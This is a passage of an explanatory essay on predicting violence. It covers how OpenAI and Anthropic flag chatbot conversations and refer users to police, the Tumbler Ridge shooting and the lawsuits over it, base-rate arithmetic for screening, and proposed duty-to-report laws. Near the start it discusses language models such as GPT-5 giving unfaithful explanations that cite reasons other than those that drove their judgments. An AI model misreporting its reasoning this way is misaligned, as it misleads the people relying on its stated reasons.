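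Hudon worries most about omissions, because a report can read smoothly even when a crucial fact is missing. In one evaluation he cites, summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained invented material in two of 100 cases but left something out in 25. If a summary omitted that Mark had been sober during an earlier fight, the formulation that blamed his drinking would look much stronger than it is.

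Hudon concedes that human experts also leave things out, disagree and have biases, and says that the fair comparison is between two imperfect systems. The reasons experts give may also not be the ones that led to their judgments. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, found that controlling the order in which assessors received case information did not protect their judgments of criminal risk from irrelevant context. The worse bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues became stricter after someone else's arrest for a violent crime. Few judges would give that as a reason for jailing somebody, and some may not have known that it influenced them.

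These findings don't directly compare the reasons each clinician gave with what drove that clinician's judgment, so they don't show that clinicians' reasons are as unreliable as GPT-5's. But they make it hard to reject language models just because their explanations can be wrong. Personal accountability also didn't stop Grigson from claiming to be "100% sure" about a man he had never examined.

A court may want reasons so that people can correct mistakes or learn what they need to change. Human decision-makers often fail to give reasons that help with either. New York Focus' *Demystifying the New York Parole Board's Murky Decisions* (2023) describes a prisoner named Dixon who had developed anti-violence programs and worked toward a degree. The board denied him parole in phrases so vague that he did not know how to prepare for his next hearing, and he needed two more years to win his release.

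An unfaithful explanation from a language model could be worse than a vague one. If the model attributed Mark's score to his drinking when something else had produced it, he might spend two years getting sober and then receive the same score. The VRAG at least shows where his seven points came from, although some came from his parents' divorce, which he can't change.

If only accuracy matters, GPT-5's unreliable explanations are no reason to reject its predictions. The nurses Kahneman and Klein describe had hunches worth listening to before they could explain them. A lawyer who doubts a language model's stated reason can also ask for the case to be run again without the fact it cited, as many times as necessary, which is impossible with a psychiatrist who has already met the patient.

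## AI systems that judge intent from conversations

The 113 transcripts given to GPT-5 came from prisoners who knew that a parole board was assessing them. AI companies also run software that scans ordinary chatbot conversations for signs of violence. Almost all of the people in those conversations are harmless, and few are thinking about assessment when they type. A company that finds a violent message wants to know what the writer means to do now, whereas a parole board wants to know whether someone will commit a crime over several years.

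### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company behind ChatGPT handles such messages:

1. **Automated flag.** Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes blocklists, reasoning models, and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories.
2. **Human review.** Trained staff read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
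3. **Investigation.** In a small number of serious cases, staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria".
4. **Referral.** If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

The first step is statistical prediction on a huge scale, and the later steps add human judgment. The third step resembles structured professional judgment. But OpenAI's post doesn't list its criteria, so readers can't compare them with those of any tested instrument.

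OpenAI has changed how it describes the standard for calling the police. The earliest wording in the table comes from a letter to a Canadian minister from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. The second comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and the third from the April 2026 post.

| Period | What could lead to a referral |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as described later | "credible and imminent planning" |
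| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user never states a target, means or timing |

OpenAI was already using the more flexible criteria by February 2026, when O'Leary described them. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had adopted them but had not received an answer by the time it published its report.

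A threat is something a person expresses, whereas a risk is a probability that someone else has to estimate. The April wording therefore lets staff refer a user who never announces a plan. This makes sense because most targeted attackers make no direct threat, but it requires staff to infer more. None of the three wordings sets a minimum probability of attack, so two reviewers could agree that a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone this month and still disagree about whether the risk is "credible". In 1981, Monahan found the same gap in American commitment laws.

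Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a published rule that it discloses user data to governments only in response to a valid legal order, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. According to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 also lets Anthropic share conversations with police unprompted, on its own "good faith belief", which would give it more discretion.

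Anthropic also reports that banned users filed about 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 and that it reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of appeals. These figures cover bans of every kind, and the low reversal rate could mean either that the company makes few mistakes or that it seldom admits them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on when a chatbot should end a conversation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Claude can end some harmful conversations, but not when users may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. Ending a chat stops the chatbot from helping an attacker, but it also removes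 a chance to calm someone down or direct them to help, and leaves reviewers with less evidence.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the lawsuits later filed by victims, their families and the provincial government.

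The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) recounts that some thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary later wrote that the company had not found planning that met its threshold.

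Accounts differ on who made that decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff debated alerting the police and decided against it, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian.

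Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found this account only after the killer's name became public. In the spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the litigation had grown to 37 claims by the time 30 more plaintiffs joined. Survivors who sued in September allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

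Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. The company denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

Those numbers help OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her. They help less on the question of warning, because 1,800 refused prompts gave the company a lot to notice. The total does not show how many refusals concerned violence, or how many came before the review in June 2025.

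On December 3, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The public may soon be able to compare both sides' descriptions with what Van Rootselaar wrote. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### What reviewers could have known in June 2025

The reviewers in June 2025 could see several days of messages about gun violence, and some of them were alarmed. They could not know that Van Rootselaar would open another account or carry out the killings the following February. Knowing this now makes it easy to read the messages as an obvious warning.

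The reviewers were also looking for imminent violence, and the attack was about eight months away. They may have been right that no violence was imminent, but imminence was the wrong test for a user who might become violent within a year.

Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming that month, which nobody outside OpenAI seems to know. If there were five, OpenAI could have referred them all and the police could have visited each one, but 50,000 referrals would have overwhelmed the police with reports about harmless people.

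O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. But she wrote this 16 days after the attack, when she already knew which account mattered. A better test would give reviewers every account that OpenAI banned for violence that June, without identifying Van Rootselaar's, and count how many they would refer under the new criteria. OpenAI might be able to do something close to this. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would recheck previously flagged cases against its new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

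The law professor Michael Geist thinks OpenAI's critics rely too much on hindsight. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that the company should answer for what its process was and whether it followed that process. On that view, the allegation that leaders overruled the safety team is one of the most important in the case, because it concerns what people at OpenAI believed before anyone died. Even if the allegation is true, the plaintiffs would need to show that a referral to the police would probably have made a difference. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist alerted the police, but they questioned Poddar and let him go.

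### A billion users

An example with invented numbers shows how hard screening is. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot over a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of the 100, a sensitivity of 90%, and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, far fewer than any existing instrument for predicting violence would.

The software flags about 100,000 people, and 90 of them are planning an attack. Only about one flag in 1,100 is right.

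Staff then read the flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, this would take about eight people working for a year, which is manageable. If they pass on 90% of the real planners and only 0.9% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 100, the final list would contain 81 planners and about 900 other people. After two very accurate rounds of screening, a person on the list would have about an 8% chance of planning an attack, and 19 of the 100 planners would be missing from it.

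The result depends heavily on how many planners there are to begin with:

| People planning an attack | Flags that are right | Right after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 47% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Some people who plan attacks also change their minds, so the share of people on the list who would attack someone is even lower.

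A likelihood ratio of 100 may also be too high, because staff read the same words that triggered the flag. A short story realistic enough to trigger a false flag may fool them too. Police can look for new evidence, such as whether the person owns a gun or has frightened their family. An 8% chance could easily justify a quiet check of this kind, given how bad a missed attack would be, but it would not justify sending armed officers into the person's home.

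OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, how many involved a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The total also doesn't show how many referrals were right. Out of 200, OpenAI could have found 16 people planning violence (8%) or 180 (90%).

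OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

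If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer says he is innocent, and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies could matter a great deal, because a user who types "yes, tonight" might be agreeing to kill someone or to go for a walk, and only the chatbot's previous message would show which. The arrest doesn't prove the referral was right, since the police may have arrested him mainly because of it.

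OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but has not committed to particular statistics. To measure how accurate its referrals are, the company would need to find out what the police learned about each person it referred. To measure what it misses, it would also need to follow up some of the people it flagged but did not refer, and check whether known attackers had used ChatGPT without being flagged.

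### Telling a plan from a story

A formula that predicts arrest can learn from police records, but no such record exists for intentions. A man who planned an attack and then gave up leaves the same police record as a man who talked about one without meaning it. Companies therefore have to train and test their systems mostly on invented conversations or on staff members' opinions about real ones, and those opinions may be wrong. GPT-5's success with the parole transcripts doesn't show whether it can judge intent, because Laqueur and Copus tested its predictions against arrests.

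Suppose four people each ask a chatbot about poisoning a husband. One is writing a crime novel, another is furious after a row, a third is researching a historical murder and the fourth intends to do it. Their first messages might be almost identical, but their later ones are more likely to differ. The novelist needs a plausible death but doesn't need to know what heart medication a real man takes or when he will be home alone. The angry person usually writes about the row and may be calmer the next morning. A system that reacts only to violent words would treat all four alike, and might miss the fourth if she wrote politely.

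Judging intent also requires noticing change. A user who has written gory fiction for three years is less worrying than one who started asking about violence last week, after losing a job, and has begun to mention a former manager by name. The VRAG could not detect such a change because nearly all its items concern the past. A chatbot could in principle, but only if its software connects messages from different conversations, and it might still miss the change if the person uses more than one account.

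OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. They are meant to help ChatGPT connect warning signs across conversations. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. If a user says on Monday that they want to hurt someone and asks an innocent-looking question on Thursday, ChatGPT can take Monday's conversation into account when it answers.

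The company tested ChatGPT on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and counted how often it gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% better | 50% better |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% better | 39% better |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. An improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 25% to 38% or from 50% to 76%, and the second would leave far fewer unsafe replies. The company also scored the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat a user as a risk in later chats.

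These tests measure how often ChatGPT gives the reply its designers had already decided was right, not how often real people who write such messages go on to hurt someone. A system could give the intended reply every time and still be useless for deciding whom to report. This matters less for the system's actual purpose, because wrongly refusing to answer one question does little harm. OpenAI also found no meaningful difference in how much users liked the replies in everyday chats with and without the summaries.

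People who are planning violence also have a reason to hide it. A recidivism score is based mainly on court and prison records, which the person cannot edit, but users choose what they tell a chatbot. Some will lie about why they are asking, and others will switch to another company's product. So a system that catches 90% of planners in a test where they write openly may catch far fewer in practice. Publicity about police referrals could lower the figure further. It could also drive away harmless people who want to talk about their violent thoughts, as Szmukler feared would happen with psychiatric patients.

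A system that judges intent needs a way to handle unclear cases. The MacArthur tree, for example, left some patients unclassified. Unlike a formula, a chatbot can ask the user questions. If a user writes "he deserves to die", ChatGPT could ask who he is and what happened. A liar may give a false answer, but many people would explain that they meant a character in a television series. If the user's intent is still unclear, the company can choose a mild response, such as suggesting a crisis line, without deciding whether the user is dangerous.

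### Should companies have a duty to warn?

The legal idea behind the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits goes back to *Tarasoff*. People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The California court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients, and held that protecting someone in serious danger outweighs a patient's interest in confidentiality.

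OpenAI replies that it has no such relationship with its users and does not share the duty of "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person." Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar defense in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In that case, OpenAI also says it could not have known what the attacker planned.

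The comparison with therapists is weak in some respects. Moore was a trained psychologist who had met Poddar and heard the threat himself, while OpenAI's reviewers had only text from a stranger. If they found no credible plan and no particular victim in June 2025, even a therapist in their position might not have had a duty under *Tarasoff*. The newly unsealed conversations may show whether the text they saw contained such a plan or victim.

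The judges in *Tarasoff* relied partly on the therapist's relationship with the patient, but they also weighed the harms of warning and of staying silent, and decided that some unnecessary warnings were worth accepting to save lives. That argument applies to a chatbot company too, particularly when nobody else has seen the messages. If the company already scans conversations and pays people to read them, users have also lost much of the privacy that its silence would protect.

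In a post for a Canadian internet law clinic, Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, so she sees no reason for AI companies to set their own threshold. She also thinks companies will tend to do nothing as long as they face no consequences for getting the decision wrong. The reported disagreement inside OpenAI is consistent with this, though staff can also disagree for good reasons.

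Critics of such a duty have several objections:

- **It requires surveillance.** In a separate piece, Geist (2026) argues that a company can identify dangerous users only by analyzing everyone's private exchanges. A law could therefore turn a practice that some companies have chosen into one that all of them must follow.
- **It would spread.** Geist's newspaper column points out that technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents. A duty that applied to chatbots could soon apply to nearly everything people write.
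- **It could bypass the courts.** The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that police could receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.
- **It would expose harmless people.** Osman (2026) reports advocates' fears that attempts to prevent future tragedies could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges with chatbots. Geist adds that if the threshold is too low, users could face police investigations "or worse".

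The arithmetic makes the last objection seem the strongest. If a law punished companies for failing to report an attacker but not for reporting harmless people, companies would protect themselves by lowering their thresholds for reporting. In the invented example, a company that skipped the second review would catch nine more planners but report about 99,000 more harmless people.

European law offers users little protection here. The EU bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile, but the ban mainly binds the police and those acting for them, and a conversation about a planned attack is more than a profile. In the United States, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

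Canada is considering a law that would require chatbot companies to be more open about how they report users to the police, without requiring them to report anyone. Under Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, a chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications they made, and to which agencies. The bill was still before Parliament in October, when Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) listed freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects.

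The bill is close to what Geist wanted, since he called for companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. The regulator would learn the circumstances of each notification, but the bill does not specifically require companies to find out whether the person had been planning anything. Without that information, the regulator could not tell how well a company judges whom to report.

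A duty to report only explicit, serious threats against an identifiable person would be easier to defend than a general duty to report dangerous users. It would stay close to *Tarasoff*, and companies would have less reason to report people for dark fiction or a bad mood. But based on OpenAI's account of what happened in June 2025, it might not have covered Van Rootselaar.
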